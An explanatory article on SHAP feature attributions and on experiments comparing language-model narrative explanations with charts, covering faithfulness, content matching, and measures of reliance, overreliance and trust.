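# Written narratives versus charts for explaining AI predictions: effects on understanding and reliance

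## Attribution charts, tables and written narratives

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a model made a particular prediction. One of the most common types of explanation is a feature attribution, a list of numbers showing how much each input (a "feature", such as the floor area of a house or the age of a borrower) raised or lowered the prediction. Software usually displays the list as a bar chart, a table or a plot of arrows. A language model can also turn the numbers into a few sentences, called a narrative explanation, and several research groups have built systems that do this since 2023. These groups expect people without statistical training to follow a paragraph more easily than a chart. Experiments comparing the formats need to test whether these readers understand the prediction better and catch more mistakes, or just feel more confident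 and agree with the AI more often.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

The best-known narrative systems start from SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP needs a baseline: the prediction one would expect from the model without knowing anything about the case, in practice its average output over a set of background data. Each feature then gets a positive or negative contribution, and together the contributions cover the whole distance from the baseline to the prediction:

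$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_M$$

Here f(x) is the prediction for case x, φ₀ is the baseline, and φ₁ to φ_M are the contributions of the M features. For example, a model that predicts house prices in thousands of dollars has a baseline of 200 and predicts 250 for one house. Size contributes +40, location +25 and age −15, and 200 + 40 + 25 − 15 = 250.

A SHAP value such as +40 is the average change in the expected price when a feature is revealed, taken over every order in which the three facts about the house could be revealed. The order can matter because features interact. If size moves the estimate by 36 when it comes first, 40 when it comes second and 44 when it comes last, its SHAP value is 40, because size takes each position in two of the six possible orders. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive attribution meets three conditions: the contributions add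 up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution doesn't fall when the model changes so that the feature counts for more. Exact values take a lot of computation, so software usually approximates them.

The owner can't use any of this to work out what an extension would do to the price. The +40 compares this house with the model's average prediction, and it describes the model, not the housing market. The results can also look odd. In an example from the documentation for SHAP's *waterfall plot*, a capital gain of 2,174 dollars sharply lowers one person's predicted chance of earning over 50,000 dollars a year. The plot for that person can't show how the prediction would change with a different gain, and finding out why the model behaves this way would require a closer look at the data.

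### One house in four formats

As a table, the house looks like this (the feature values are invented, like everything else about it):

| Feature | This house | Contribution (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 200 |
| Size | 160 square metres | +40 |
| Location | Riverside | +25 |
| Age | 45 years | −15 |
| Prediction | | 250 |

A bar chart has one horizontal bar per feature, usually with the longest bar at the top. The bars for size and location extend right from a zero line, and the shorter bar for age extends left.

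A force plot shows all the contributions on a single price scale. Red arrows for size and location push right, towards higher prices, and a blue arrow for age pushes left. They meet at the prediction, 250. The red band usually runs from 185 to 250 and the blue one from 250 to 265, so the baseline of 200 lies inside the red band and no arrow starts there. People who expect to start at 200 and follow the contributions to 250 can do so more easily in a waterfall plot, which stacks them as steps.

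And a short narrative:

> The model predicts a price of 250,000 dollars, which is 50,000 above its baseline. The size of the house adds the most, at 40,000, while its location adds 25,000 and its age subtracts 15,000.

A bar chart is one of the best ways to compare magnitudes, because anyone can see that one bar is much longer than another. A table gives exact values but leaves readers to compare them. In a narrative, the writer has to state every comparison the reader is meant to make, and may leave out the figures entirely. Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024) tested prompts for house-price narratives in *LLMs for XAI*. One prompt told the language model to mention every feature value and contribution, and another told it to mention none, so two outputs that both count as narratives can give readers very different information.

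The sign of a SHAP value is easy to interpret when a model predicts a price, because plus means a higher price, but it is harder when the model predicts a category. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) presents one loan applicant's SHAP values as bare numbers, as a flat description and as a narrative. The credit amount has a value of +0.13, the applicant's age has −0.12, and the model predicts a good credit risk. Positive values push towards "bad risk" here, but a lay reader would probably take the plus as a point in the applicant's favour. Only the narrative explains what the signs mean. If its readers did better in a test, the cause might therefore be that explanation rather than the narrative form.

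Charts and narratives can both leave out features. A waterfall plot shows ten rows by default and combines the smallest contributions into one of them, so the reader can see that some features are missing and how much they contribute together. The force plot in the SHAP library removes the label of any feature whose contribution is under 5 per cent of the total, ignoring signs. If our house also had a garage worth +3, the plot would still show its red segment, but without a label. A paragraph that left out the garage would give no sign that anything was missing. Readers who have the numbers can check for omissions, because the full set of figures adds up to the prediction. If the age row is deleted from the table, the remaining figures come to 265, which doesn't match the prediction. Readers can't make this check when a narrative replaces the figures with words such as "considerably" and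 "somewhat".

The clearest advantage of prose is that it can explain what a feature means. Readers who don't know the scale can't interpret "Material quality: 5", but a sentence can explain it. That sentence can also be misleading. Zytek and her co-authors give the example of calling a rating of 5 out of 10 "high".

### What a narrator adds

The house narrative above stays close to the table. A language model with a looser brief might produce something more like this:

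> Families will pay more for a house this large, and the popular riverside setting adds to its appeal. But buyers worry about repairs in an older building, so the price is a little lower.

The narrative reads better, but hardly any of it comes from the attribution, which contains nothing about families or repairs. The model may have predicted a lower price for the house because most of the older houses in its data were in one poor district.

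*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) distinguishes a narrative's faithfulness from the assumptions it contains. A narrative is faithful if it correctly reports each feature's rank, sign and value from the table that the language model received. The reasons it gives for a feature's effect are assumptions, because the table contains no evidence for or against them. In the paper's example, a model predicts whether a football team will have the man of the match. A checker can use the table to confirm that a large number of fouls lowered the team's chances. The language model drew on general knowledge or common opinion to add that "aggressive play is generally not appreciated in football", because the researchers' prompt asked for short suggestions as to why a feature could have had its effect.

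Causal wording is a subtler addition. In Cedro and Martens's loan narrative, the model "starts by looking at" the credit amount, the age then acts as a counterweight, and being a renter softens the concern further. This makes the five SHAP values pleasant to read, but SHAP averages over every possible order of the features, so the values don't show any sequence in which the model used them. These links between features are the part of the narrative that the attribution supports least. Yet Cedro and Martens count continuous structure and cause-and-effect mechanisms among the four properties that make a text a narrative (the others are fluency and varied vocabulary). They regard text without them as mere description, which leaves readers to piece the story together themselves.

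To call a house "larger", a narrator also needs a size to compare it with, which a bare list of SHAP values doesn't include. The *LLMs for XAI* prompts included each feature's average partly for this reason. If the table gives an average of, say, 120 square metres, the claim that our house is "larger than average" can be checked.

Some additions are simply wrong. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) print a sample story in which a rejected loan applicant lives "in their own house", although the table above it lists his housing as "rent". They used the language model's first response rather than choosing among several, which makes the mistake more informative than a polished example would have been.

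### From templates to language-model narrators

Computers were turning attributions into sentences well before GPT-4. Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018) generated text from the output of LIME, another attribution method, in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*. The simplest technique is a template, a fixed sentence with gaps for the feature names and numbers. A template can't invent anything, but the result is formulaic. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) compared templates with GPT-3.5 in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, where the features were the words of a film review or news item. Their ten participants rated GPT-3.5's texts highest by far. But GPT-3.5 did not report the numbers reliably, and in one case it singled out two of the least important words. In *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions* (2023), Burton, Al Moubayed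 and Enshaei trained BART and T5, two language models smaller than GPT-3.5, on explanations written by experts.

XAIstories, the system in *Tell Me a Story!*, needed no such training. Martens and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of the data, an explanation of how SHAP works, the predicted class, whether the prediction was correct, and the table of SHAP values. They asked it for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about the most important features. Most of the members of the public they surveyed found the stories convincing.

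Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) then built *Explingo*, in which a Narrator, running on GPT-4o, writes the text in the style of a few samples that the user supplies. A Grader, also running on GPT-4o, scores the text for accuracy, completeness and fluency, while a formula scores its length. If the scores are too low, the system can show the chart instead. Without samples, the narratives scored a perfect 4.0 for accuracy on the Grader's scale and 2.5 for fluency, which the team defined as likeness to the samples. With three hand-written samples, fluency rose to 3.7 but accuracy fell to 3.1. Part of that fall may be due to grading errors, since the Grader seems to have marked words like "larger" as wrong when it had no averages to check them against. The best overall results came from combining one hand-written sample with three machine-made ones that had already passed the Grader, which gave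 an accuracy score of 3.8.

Templates are still in use. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses them, alongside another method, to keep the sentences tied to the attribution. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), a method for image models, uses fixed rules instead of a language model to rule out invented content, but its rules report at most three features, and only ones that support the prediction. Applied to our house, such a template would mention size and location but not age. The description would be true, but a buyer wouldn't learn from it that anything had lowered the predicted price.

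Martens and colleagues argue for written narratives on the grounds that AI researchers design explanations for people like themselves, while the people affected want an account they can follow. Analysts in banking and fraud detection were already writing such accounts by hand. Martens and colleagues also cite communication research suggesting that lay audiences take in narratives faster than logical-scientific descriptions, remember them better and find them more persuasive. Zytek and colleagues add that many people have trouble with graphs, and that a text is a first step towards a conversation in which users could ask follow-up questions.

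Someone has to choose which features to include in a written narrative, just as in a chart, and the reader of a paragraph is less likely to notice that choice. Explingo passes its Narrator only the features with the largest contributions, and XAIstories limits its request to the most important ones. This weakens one argument for narratives. According to MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*, a bar plot quickly becomes unwieldy with more than 100 features. Kalyan Veeramachaneni of the Explingo team, quoted in the article, said that researchers have to choose what to show in a plot and that natural language removes the need to choose.

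### Liking, understanding, trusting and following

Persuasiveness is odd to list as a benefit, since a persuasive explanation of a wrong prediction does harm. Whether a narrative "works" therefore depends on which outcome the experimenter measures.

| Outcome | What it records | With the house |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which format people like better or choose | "Would you rather have the chart or the paragraph?" |
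| Perceived understanding | How well people say they understand | "I understand why the model predicted 250", rated from 1 to 5 |
| Comprehension | Answers to questions that have right and wrong answers | "Which feature lowered the prediction?" (age) |
| Perceived trust | How far people say they trust the prediction or the model | "I trust this estimate", rated from 1 to 5 |
| Reliance | How often people's decisions follow the prediction | A buyer offers 250 |
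| Overreliance | Following the prediction when it is wrong | A buyer offers 250 for a house worth 190 |

In a pilot survey with 20 participants, Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni asked how far people agreed that "the explanation helps me know when I should trust the algorithm". The answers are people's own ratings of the explanation, although the wording could suggest a test of their judgement. To test whether an explanation helps people know when to trust an algorithm, an experimenter has to show them both right and wrong predictions and count how many of each they follow.

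Even a count of decisions can mislead. In the last of Martens and colleagues' surveys, respondents answered three questions about the model that had known answers. For a fourth, they played a bank employee and decided on the loan themselves. The researchers scored that decision by whether it matched the model's, though they acknowledged there was no prior reason why it should. This score can't distinguish overreliance on a wrong prediction from sensible agreement with a correct one.

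Participants in the 2018 study by Forrest and colleagues rated the generated text above the version without it, but their comprehension results were less clear-cut.

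## How to set up a fair comparison and what to measure

Whether a result like this is evidence for written explanations depends on what the researchers compared the text with.

### Text instead of the chart, or beside it

In a replacement design, one group gets the chart and another gets the text. In an addition design, everyone gets the chart and some people also get the text. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) used an addition design in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showing people the same charts with and without text beside them. If the text helps in such an experiment, it is useful alongside the chart, but it could still be a poor substitute for it, because readers who had both could use either one to make sense of the other.

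Replacing the chart with a narrative can understate the narrative's value, because a narrative that does worse than a chart might still be useful next to it. Replacement also removes the reader's best means of checking the text. If the narrative wrongly says that the age of the house adds 15,000 dollars, the reader has no chart with a bar pointing left to show that age lowers the prediction.

An experiment comparing charts with narratives also needs a group that sees only the prediction. Without one, if narrative readers make better decisions, researchers can't tell whether the narrative helped or the chart confused people who would have done just as well with the prediction alone. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, included a prediction-only group but no chart group, so their experiment can show what narratives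 add to a prediction, but not whether a chart would have added the same. An experiment with four groups (prediction only, chart, text, and both) would allow all these comparisons, but would need many more participants.

The chart also has to be a fair opponent, with a key if the text explains what the numbers mean.

### Keeping the facts the same

A content-matched comparison gives both groups the same facts, so that only the presentation differs. This is difficult when a language model writes the narratives, because it tends to add information that the chart lacks. If the text defines the features, its readers will score better on comprehension questions, and prose will look easier to understand than it is. Added reasons, such as "families will pay more for a house this large", can make readers feel they understand more, even if the language model made them up.

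Information about the model's accuracy is a particular problem for trust ratings. In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, one of the texts accompanied a heat map that marked a suspected defect on a circuit board. The text included a result from an earlier study, in which such heat maps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. Readers who trusted the model more after seeing these figures may have been responding sensibly to them, but the same figures could have appeared in a caption under the heat map.

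To match the content, an experimenter can list every fact in the narrative and, if the chart lacks it, either add it to the chart or delete it from the text. If the text describes our house as larger than the average of 120 square metres, the chart needs a column of averages. Any mention of families has to be deleted from the text. The experimenter can also control for the mere presence of text with a placebic explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains no relevant information.

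Two formats probably can't be matched perfectly. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) generated a plain text and a story from the same set of facts and kept their lengths within 10 per cent of each other, yet they still describe their experiment as a comparison of two complete packages, because the wording makes different facts stand out. Matching may be unnecessary when choosing between two finished products. For example, a bank can test two screens as they are to find out which one its staff use better, as long as it doesn't conclude that prose in general works better than charts.

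### Who sees what, and for how long

In a within-subject experiment, every participant uses both formats. People vary a lot in how they use rating scales and how comfortable they are with numbers, so comparing each person's results across the two formats removes much of the noise. But the first format can affect how people use the second. Someone who has just read in a narrative that the baseline is the model's average prediction will find the next force plot easier, which makes charts look better than they are. If everyone starts with charts, practice with the task will inflate the results for narratives instead.

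When participants see both formats, researchers usually have half of them start with each. This spreads the practice evenly, but reading a text first can help people read charts even if the reverse isn't true. Truss and colleagues balanced the order this way and still found that the order affected how much the text raised perceived understanding. They therefore also analysed the first half of each session separately, when participants had seen only one format.

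In a between-subject experiment, each person sees only one format, so nothing carries over from one format to another, but the experiment needs more participants. Marusich and colleagues recruited 320, or 40 for each combination of four conditions and two datasets. Each participant made 20 decisions on cases drawn at random from a larger set, so the AI was right more often for some participants than for others. This adds noise, and in a small experiment one format could get better AI advice by chance. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, avoided this problem by having the AI make six mistakes in 24 cases, at the same points in the sequence for everyone. Participants changed formats halfway through, and the AI made three mistakes in each half.

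Whether participants get feedback also matters. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right, so they could learn how reliable the AI was. A bank employee, by contrast, may wait years to find out whether a loan was a good idea.

Narratives can also look faster than they are. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the text appeared word by word, and the response buttons and the timer started only when it was complete. The recorded times therefore leave out most of the reading. The wait might also have changed people's decisions by giving them extra time to think, which the prediction-only group didn't have to take. A fairer test would keep the buttons available throughout and measure the time from when the case appears until the person answers. If narrative readers score higher but take twice as long, the experimenter needs to find out whether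 chart readers would score as high given the same amount of time.

### Three kinds of error

If every prediction in the experiment is right, a more persuasive format will always look like a better one. The cases therefore have to include errors, but "the AI was wrong" can mean three things:

| Error | With the house | How a reader could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction, faithfully explained | The text reports every contribution correctly, but the house is worth 190, not 250 | Knowledge of houses, or a contribution that makes no sense for this one |
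| Narration that misreports the attribution | The prediction is right, but the text says that age adds 15,000 | Comparing the text with the table, or adding up the figures |
| Attribution that itself misleads | Text and table agree that location adds 25,000, but the model would predict the same price anywhere in the city | Changing the location and running the model again |

Attributions can mislead when features are correlated. If large houses are mostly by the river, some attribution methods will credit location with part of the effect of size. A narrative that repeats this error still matches the attribution table, so a checker that compares the two will pass it as faithful. Neither narratives nor charts protect readers much from this kind of error, so an experiment that used no other kind would probably find no difference between the formats. Misleading explanations can greatly affect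 trust, though. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

The experimenter should vary errors in the prediction and errors in the explanation separately, because a right prediction can come with a wrong explanation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes work by Morrison and colleagues that does this. If the two kinds of error are not separated, the results are easy to misread. Suppose a narrative gives the wrong age for the house, and a careful reader rejects the prediction for that reason. If the prediction happened to be right, scoring only the decision would count this as a failure, although the reader had noticed a real mistake.

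### Ratings, questions and proxy tasks

Ratings are easy to collect and are the right way to measure whether people like a format or feel they understand it, but they are a weak substitute for observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425, explaining about 18 per cent of the variation). Raees and Papangelis point out that people may express high trust in a system just because it agrees with them.

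The wording of a comprehension question can favour one format. To answer "How much does age subtract?", narrative readers only have to find a number in a sentence, while chart readers may have to estimate it from a bar. A better question would be "How much do size and age contribute together?", because both groups have to combine two figures (the answer is +25). A question the explanation can't answer is also useful, such as what an extension would do to the predicted price. People who confidently give a figure have misunderstood what a SHAP value is, even if they can remember all three values.

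A harder test is to have people predict the model's output for a new case. This measures whether they have learned how the model behaves. Many researchers have also used it as a proxy for how well people would make decisions with the model's help, but experiments by Buçinca and colleagues suggest it's a poor one.

In one study, a simulated AI looked at photographs of food and judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. One type of explanation showed four similar plates, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In another, people made the decision themselves with the AI's recommendation, and 65 of them also saw the explanations. People predicting the AI's decision preferred the example plates, by 62 per cent to 38, while those making the decision themselves preferred the ingredient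 lists, by 63 to 37. Trust ratings reversed in the same way.

But when the AI was wrong, participants gave the right answer 48 per cent of the time with the ingredient lists and 63 per cent with the example plates. There was no reliable difference when the AI was right, or in overall accuracy, so anyone who looked only at ratings and total scores would have chosen the lists. Testing how well people could predict the AI didn't reveal the problem either, because accuracy was 64 per cent with both types.

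The two explanations contained different information, so the experiment isn't evidence that examples are a better format than lists. Different people also did the two tasks. Still, the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Their explanation for the results is that predicting the AI's output forces people to study its explanations, whereas people making a decision can save effort by accepting the recommendation. If so, a narrative could do well in a comprehension test, where participants have to read it, but not help a busy loan officer who doesn't read it.

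Even asking people to think aloud may change the result. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people talk through their decisions, eight preferred the example plates, as participants had in the prediction task.

### Twenty decisions

Counting right and wrong predictions separately gives two error rates: overreliance and its opposite, underreliance, which *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) defines as rejecting a correct recommendation. Together with overall reliance, they work out like this:

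$$\text{reliance} = \frac{\text{predictions followed}}{\text{all predictions}}$$

$$\text{overreliance} = \frac{\text{wrong predictions followed}}{\text{all wrong predictions}} \qquad \text{underreliance} = \frac{\text{right predictions rejected}}{\text{all right predictions}}$$

Imagine an experiment with 20 loan applications, each of which the participant has to approve or reject. The AI is right about 14 of them. On average, the two groups behave like this:

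| | Chart readers | Narrative readers |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed | 12 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Wrong predictions followed | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Correct decisions | 12 + 3 = 15 | 14 + 1 = 15 |
| Reliance | 15 of 20 (75%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Overreliance | 3 of 6 (50%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Underreliance | 2 of 14 (14%) | 0 of 14 (0%) |

With only two options, rejecting a wrong prediction means making the right decision, so chart readers gain three points this way and narrative readers gain one. Both groups score 15 out of 20, so someone who measured only accuracy would conclude that the format makes no difference. Narrative readers accept two more right predictions and two more wrong ones than chart readers do. Someone who measured only reliance would see that narratives make people more willing to use the AI and could mistake this for an improvement. The two scores of 15 also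 may not be worth the same to the bank if approving a bad loan costs it more than turning down a good one.

The tie depends on how often the AI is right. Replacing the chart with the narrative gains one correct decision in every seven cases where the AI is right and loses one in every three where it is wrong, so the effects cancel out when the AI is right 70 per cent of the time. If it were right in 18 of the 20 cases and people followed it at the same rates, narrative readers would score about 18 and chart readers about 16. If it were right in only 10, narrative readers would score about 12 and chart readers about 14. An experimenter can therefore make either format score higher by choosing the number of wrong cases. Experiments often need more mistakes than a real system would make, because with only six wrong cases, one decision changes a person's measured overreliance by 17 percentage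 points. The separate rates at which people follow the AI when it is right and when it is wrong are then a better guide to what would happen in practice than the total score.

A combined score for "appropriate reliance", which counts both correct predictions followed and wrong ones rejected, has the same weakness. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised this kind of score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The paper warns against treating the higher score as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

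### What people would have decided anyway

People who follow an AI's prediction aren't always relying on it, because they may have reached the same answer alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer already agrees with the advice. In many experiments, participants therefore give their own answer first, then see the AI's and decide again.

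Suppose that before seeing the AI's answers, the chart readers had been right about 9 of the 14 cases the AI got right and 4 of the 6 it got wrong. After seeing its answers, they corrected 3 of their 5 mistakes in the first set, a rate of 60 per cent, which researchers call relative AI reliance. In the second set they kept 3 of their 4 right answers, which gives a relative self-reliance of 75 per cent. Their final answers matched the AI's in three of the cases it got wrong, but they had switched from a right answer in only one of them. They had already made the other two mistakes before seeing the AI's answers.

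Published percentages can therefore differ even when people behave in the same way. Raees and Papangelis list a formula for overreliance that divides the number of right answers people gave up because of the AI by the number of cases where their first answer and the advice disagreed. Here that is 1 out of 9, or 11 per cent, instead of 50 per cent.

Twenty of the 22 experiments in their review used a procedure with two or more steps. But committing to an answer before seeing the AI's prediction makes people think, and Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Green and Chen in which this arrangement produced the best decisions. A two-step experiment could therefore find less overreliance with both narratives and charts than would occur at a bank where the prediction is on the screen from the start.

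A fair comparison also considers how well anyone could have done. A person who knows nothing about lending except that the AI is right 70 per cent of the time should follow it every time. This earns 14 points but counts as an overreliance of 100 per cent. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition partly because it treats such cases as failures of judgement. They measure reliance only where the person and the AI disagree, and compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. People can lose points relative to this ideal in two ways, by following the AI too often or too rarely and by following it in the wrong cases.

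A simplified version, which ignores the first answers, shows why the two groups need different remedies even though their scores were identical. Assume that an ideal reader could have spotted all six of the AI's mistakes. Chart readers followed 15 predictions. An ideal reader who followed 15 would have chosen the 14 right ones and one wrong one, for a score of 19. So four of the chart readers' five lost points came from choosing the wrong predictions to follow. Narrative readers followed 19 predictions and scored 15, the highest score possible for anyone who follows that many, so all of their lost points came from following the AI too often. Telling them how often it is wrong might be enough, whereas chart readers would need a better way to recognise its mistakes.

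### Hits and false alarms

Following rates can't show whether people notice that an explanation misreports the attribution, since the prediction may still be right. For this the experimenter plants seeded errors, such as a plus that should be a minus, and asks people to flag the faulty explanations. The result needs two rates:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{faulty explanations flagged}}{\text{all faulty explanations}} \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{sound explanations flagged}}{\text{all sound explanations}}$$

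Suppose 10 of 20 explanations are faulty. Chart readers flag 6 of the faulty ones and 1 of the sound ones, while narrative readers flag 8 and 5. Narratives look better if we count only the faulty explanations caught. But narrative readers also raise more false alarms, and they judge only 13 of the 20 explanations correctly, against 15 for chart readers. They are more suspicious in general but no better at telling faulty explanations from sound ones.

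Errors planted in the explanations have to be equally serious in both formats. If the chart reversed the sign of the largest contribution while the text misstated the smallest one, chart readers would look more observant. Participants should also say what is wrong, so that a lucky guess doesn't count as noticing the error. People read more carefully when told to look for mistakes, so it makes sense to run part of the experiment without a warning and see who still reports a problem.

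## Which format people prefer and say they trust

In the pilot survey by Zytek and colleagues, 12 of the 20 participants preferred narratives overall, four preferred bar charts and the other four had no preference. Each participant had seen 12 explanations, a narrative and a bar chart for each of six predictions about house prices and students' performance. They rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

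| Statement | Narrative | Bar chart | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understand how the algorithm works | 4.44 | 4.07 | 0.37 |
| The explanation is useful | 4.54 | 4.07 | 0.47 |
| It helps me know when I should trust the algorithm | 3.86 | 3.09 | 0.77 |
| It is clear and understandable | 4.55 | 3.57 | 0.98 |
| It is sufficiently detailed | 4.17 | 2.99 | 1.18 |

Participants rated narratives above charts on every statement. The gap was smallest for understanding the algorithm and largest for detail, even though both formats started from the same three SHAP contributions. The researchers had generated 180 narratives, scored them themselves and used the best in the survey, which therefore compared the charts with better narratives than a user would normally get. One of their scoring criteria also rewarded comparisons with the average and suggestions about why a feature mattered. A plain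 bar chart of SHAP values contains neither, so participants may have been responding to a real difference in detail.

The numbers are also small. If people were equally likely to prefer either format, 16 people with a preference would still split 12 to 4, or more unevenly, about 8 per cent of the time. There is also reason to be cautious about removing the charts, because five participants found them easier to understand than the narratives and six found them more informative.

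### Study plans and plausible reasons

Later surveys found stronger preferences for text, but their texts also included more content that the charts lacked. In *iLLuMinaTE*, Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) asked 114 students to imagine taking three online courses and showed them explanations of an AI's predictions about whether they would pass. The students preferred explanations from iLLuMinaTE, the team's language-model system, 89.52 per cent of the time. However, three of the four explanations on each screen came from iLLuMinaTE, so random choice would have favoured the system 75 per cent of the time. On average, students chose each iLLuMinaTE version about 30 per cent of the time and the conventional explanation about 10 per cent, which is still a clear preference but a weaker one than the 89.52 per cent figure suggests.

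One version of the iLLuMinaTE explanations scored 4.18 out of 5 for usefulness, against 3.59 for the conventional explanations. Every explanation combined a short text with a graph, so the students weren't choosing prose over charts. The conventional texts came from a template. One of them gives "this student" a 74.54 per cent chance of passing and defines features with names like "StdTimeBetweenSessions". The iLLuMinaTE texts addressed the reader as "you" and ended with a study plan for the coming weeks. When the students ranked the qualities they wanted in an explanation, they put usefulness first and help with deciding what to do second. Someone trying to pass a course would naturally like a study plan, and might have liked it just as much under a bar chart.

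The students also rated whether each explanation "lets me judge if I should trust the suggestions". This rating doesn't measure trust, because a student could agree and still decide not to trust the suggestions. The preferred format may even have made that judgement harder. The sample iLLuMinaTE texts in the paper leave out the chance of passing and use phrases such as "on track", which could describe a student with a 75 per cent chance or one with 99 per cent.

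Swamy and colleagues then used a model to estimate what the advice might achieve. Each student picked one action for the following week, and the estimated improvement in performance averaged 13.5 to 20.7 per cent, depending on the attribution method. No student actually changed how they studied, so these estimates are reliable only if the model's assumptions about what helps people pass are correct.

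*GraphXAIN* (Cedro and Martens, 2024) explains predictions from graph neural networks, models that use the links between cases as well as their features. An existing tool produced a diagram of the most important links and a list of the most important features. GPT-4o turned these into a narrative and added reasons. According to one narrative, about a basketball player with a high predicted salary, playing in more games "often signals competence and reliability", but nothing in the tool's output supports this reason.

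Machine learning researchers and practitioners rated the narratives as easier to understand, more satisfying, more convincing and better for communicating predictions than the technical output, and 95 per cent called them a valuable addition. In a survey of the general public, more than 90 per cent of respondents had also found Martens's earlier XAIstories convincing. It's hard to know how much of this is due to the format and how much to the added reasons. Ratings for trustworthiness, insightfulness, confidence and usability improved when the narrative appeared with the diagram and feature list. Specialists may be more willing to trust a text they can check against something, although lay readers might not be able to use the diagram.

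### One at a time or side by side

Most people who receive an explanation from a bank or a hospital will see it in one format, but surveys usually show people both, which may exaggerate the difference in how they rate them. In *Mind the XAI Gap*, Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of rating from the same 56 participants. An AI had used activity and sleep data to sort people into groups with good or poor well-being. For one such case, 25 participants saw a bar chart made with LIME and 31 saw a paragraph from LLaMA3 8B, a small language model. They rated what they had seen on pairs of opposites such as "confusing" and "clear", from −3 to +3. Afterwards everyone saw both formats and rated them again.

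| Average for practical qualities | Chart | Text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person saw one format | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Everyone saw both | −0.16 | 1.00 | 1.16 |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the difference in the second is statistically significant. The gap became four times as wide, so the significance is not only a result of having more ratings. The chart's rating fell by 0.33 points and the text's rose by 0.54. A chart that seems acceptable on its own apparently looks complicated next to a paragraph. The side-by-side ratings are a good guide to which format people would choose if offered both, but the separate ratings are closer to the experience of someone who sees only one explanation.

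The study gave the language model LIME explanations of other cases, and the model then inferred which features mattered in the new one, so its text wasn't a translation of the LIME chart. Its rankings were close to LIME's, with an average correlation of 0.92 over 20 cases. But in one case, the LIME chart showed that sedentary minutes counted against the person's well-being, while the paragraph mentioned low exertion and a low step count but not sedentary minutes. Participants who called the paragraph clearer were therefore comparing explanations that differed in content as well as format.

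Participants found neither format very exciting on average. On items such as "boring" or "exciting", the side-by-side averages were 0.11 for the text and −0.27 for the chart, which is not a reliable difference. The questionnaire had no item on trust or on understanding the AI. The participants were also not typical laypeople, since 39 of the 56 came from science, technology, engineering or mathematics. In the few written comments Paraschou and colleagues received, people suggested adding more context and some visual elements to the text.

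### Adding text to seven charts

The experiment by Truss and colleagues measured both perceived understanding and perceived trust more carefully than these surveys did. In August 2026, 128 people recruited online rated seven charts twice, once with a text and once without. The charts came from published studies and ranged from a heat map of the words in a biography to a SHAP plot of one patient's risk of dying. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote each text from an image of the chart and some background about the predictive model. Each text had six short parts: what the AI does, the type of chart, how to read it, what it shows in this case, an example or analogy, and why it is useful.

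With the text, average agreement that "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both gains were far larger than chance would normally produce. The median gain was 0.14 for both ratings, compared with average gains of 0.35 and 0.26, and is equivalent to rating one of the seven charts a single point higher. About 55 per cent of participants reported better understanding with the text, 19 per cent reported no change and 26 per cent reported worse understanding. Trust ratings rose for 56 per cent and fell for 20 per cent.

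Perceived understanding rose most, by 0.53 and 0.41, for the two charts that people had found hardest to understand without help. These were the heat map of a circuit board and a "beeswarm" plot, which shows a dot for every case and feature in a dataset. This pattern is plausible, but the differences between charts were small enough to be due to chance. People who seldom used tools for explaining AI gained more on both ratings than those who used them often. Since 59 per cent of the sample said they used such tools at least weekly, beginners might gain more than 0.35 and 0.26.

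Other comparisons are harder to interpret. Trust rose by 0.42 points among participants with at least a master's degree and by 0.16 among the rest, but the two groups did not reliably differ in how much their perceived understanding improved. Truss and colleagues describe the education result as exploratory and urge caution. Frequent users of AI in general also gained more trust.

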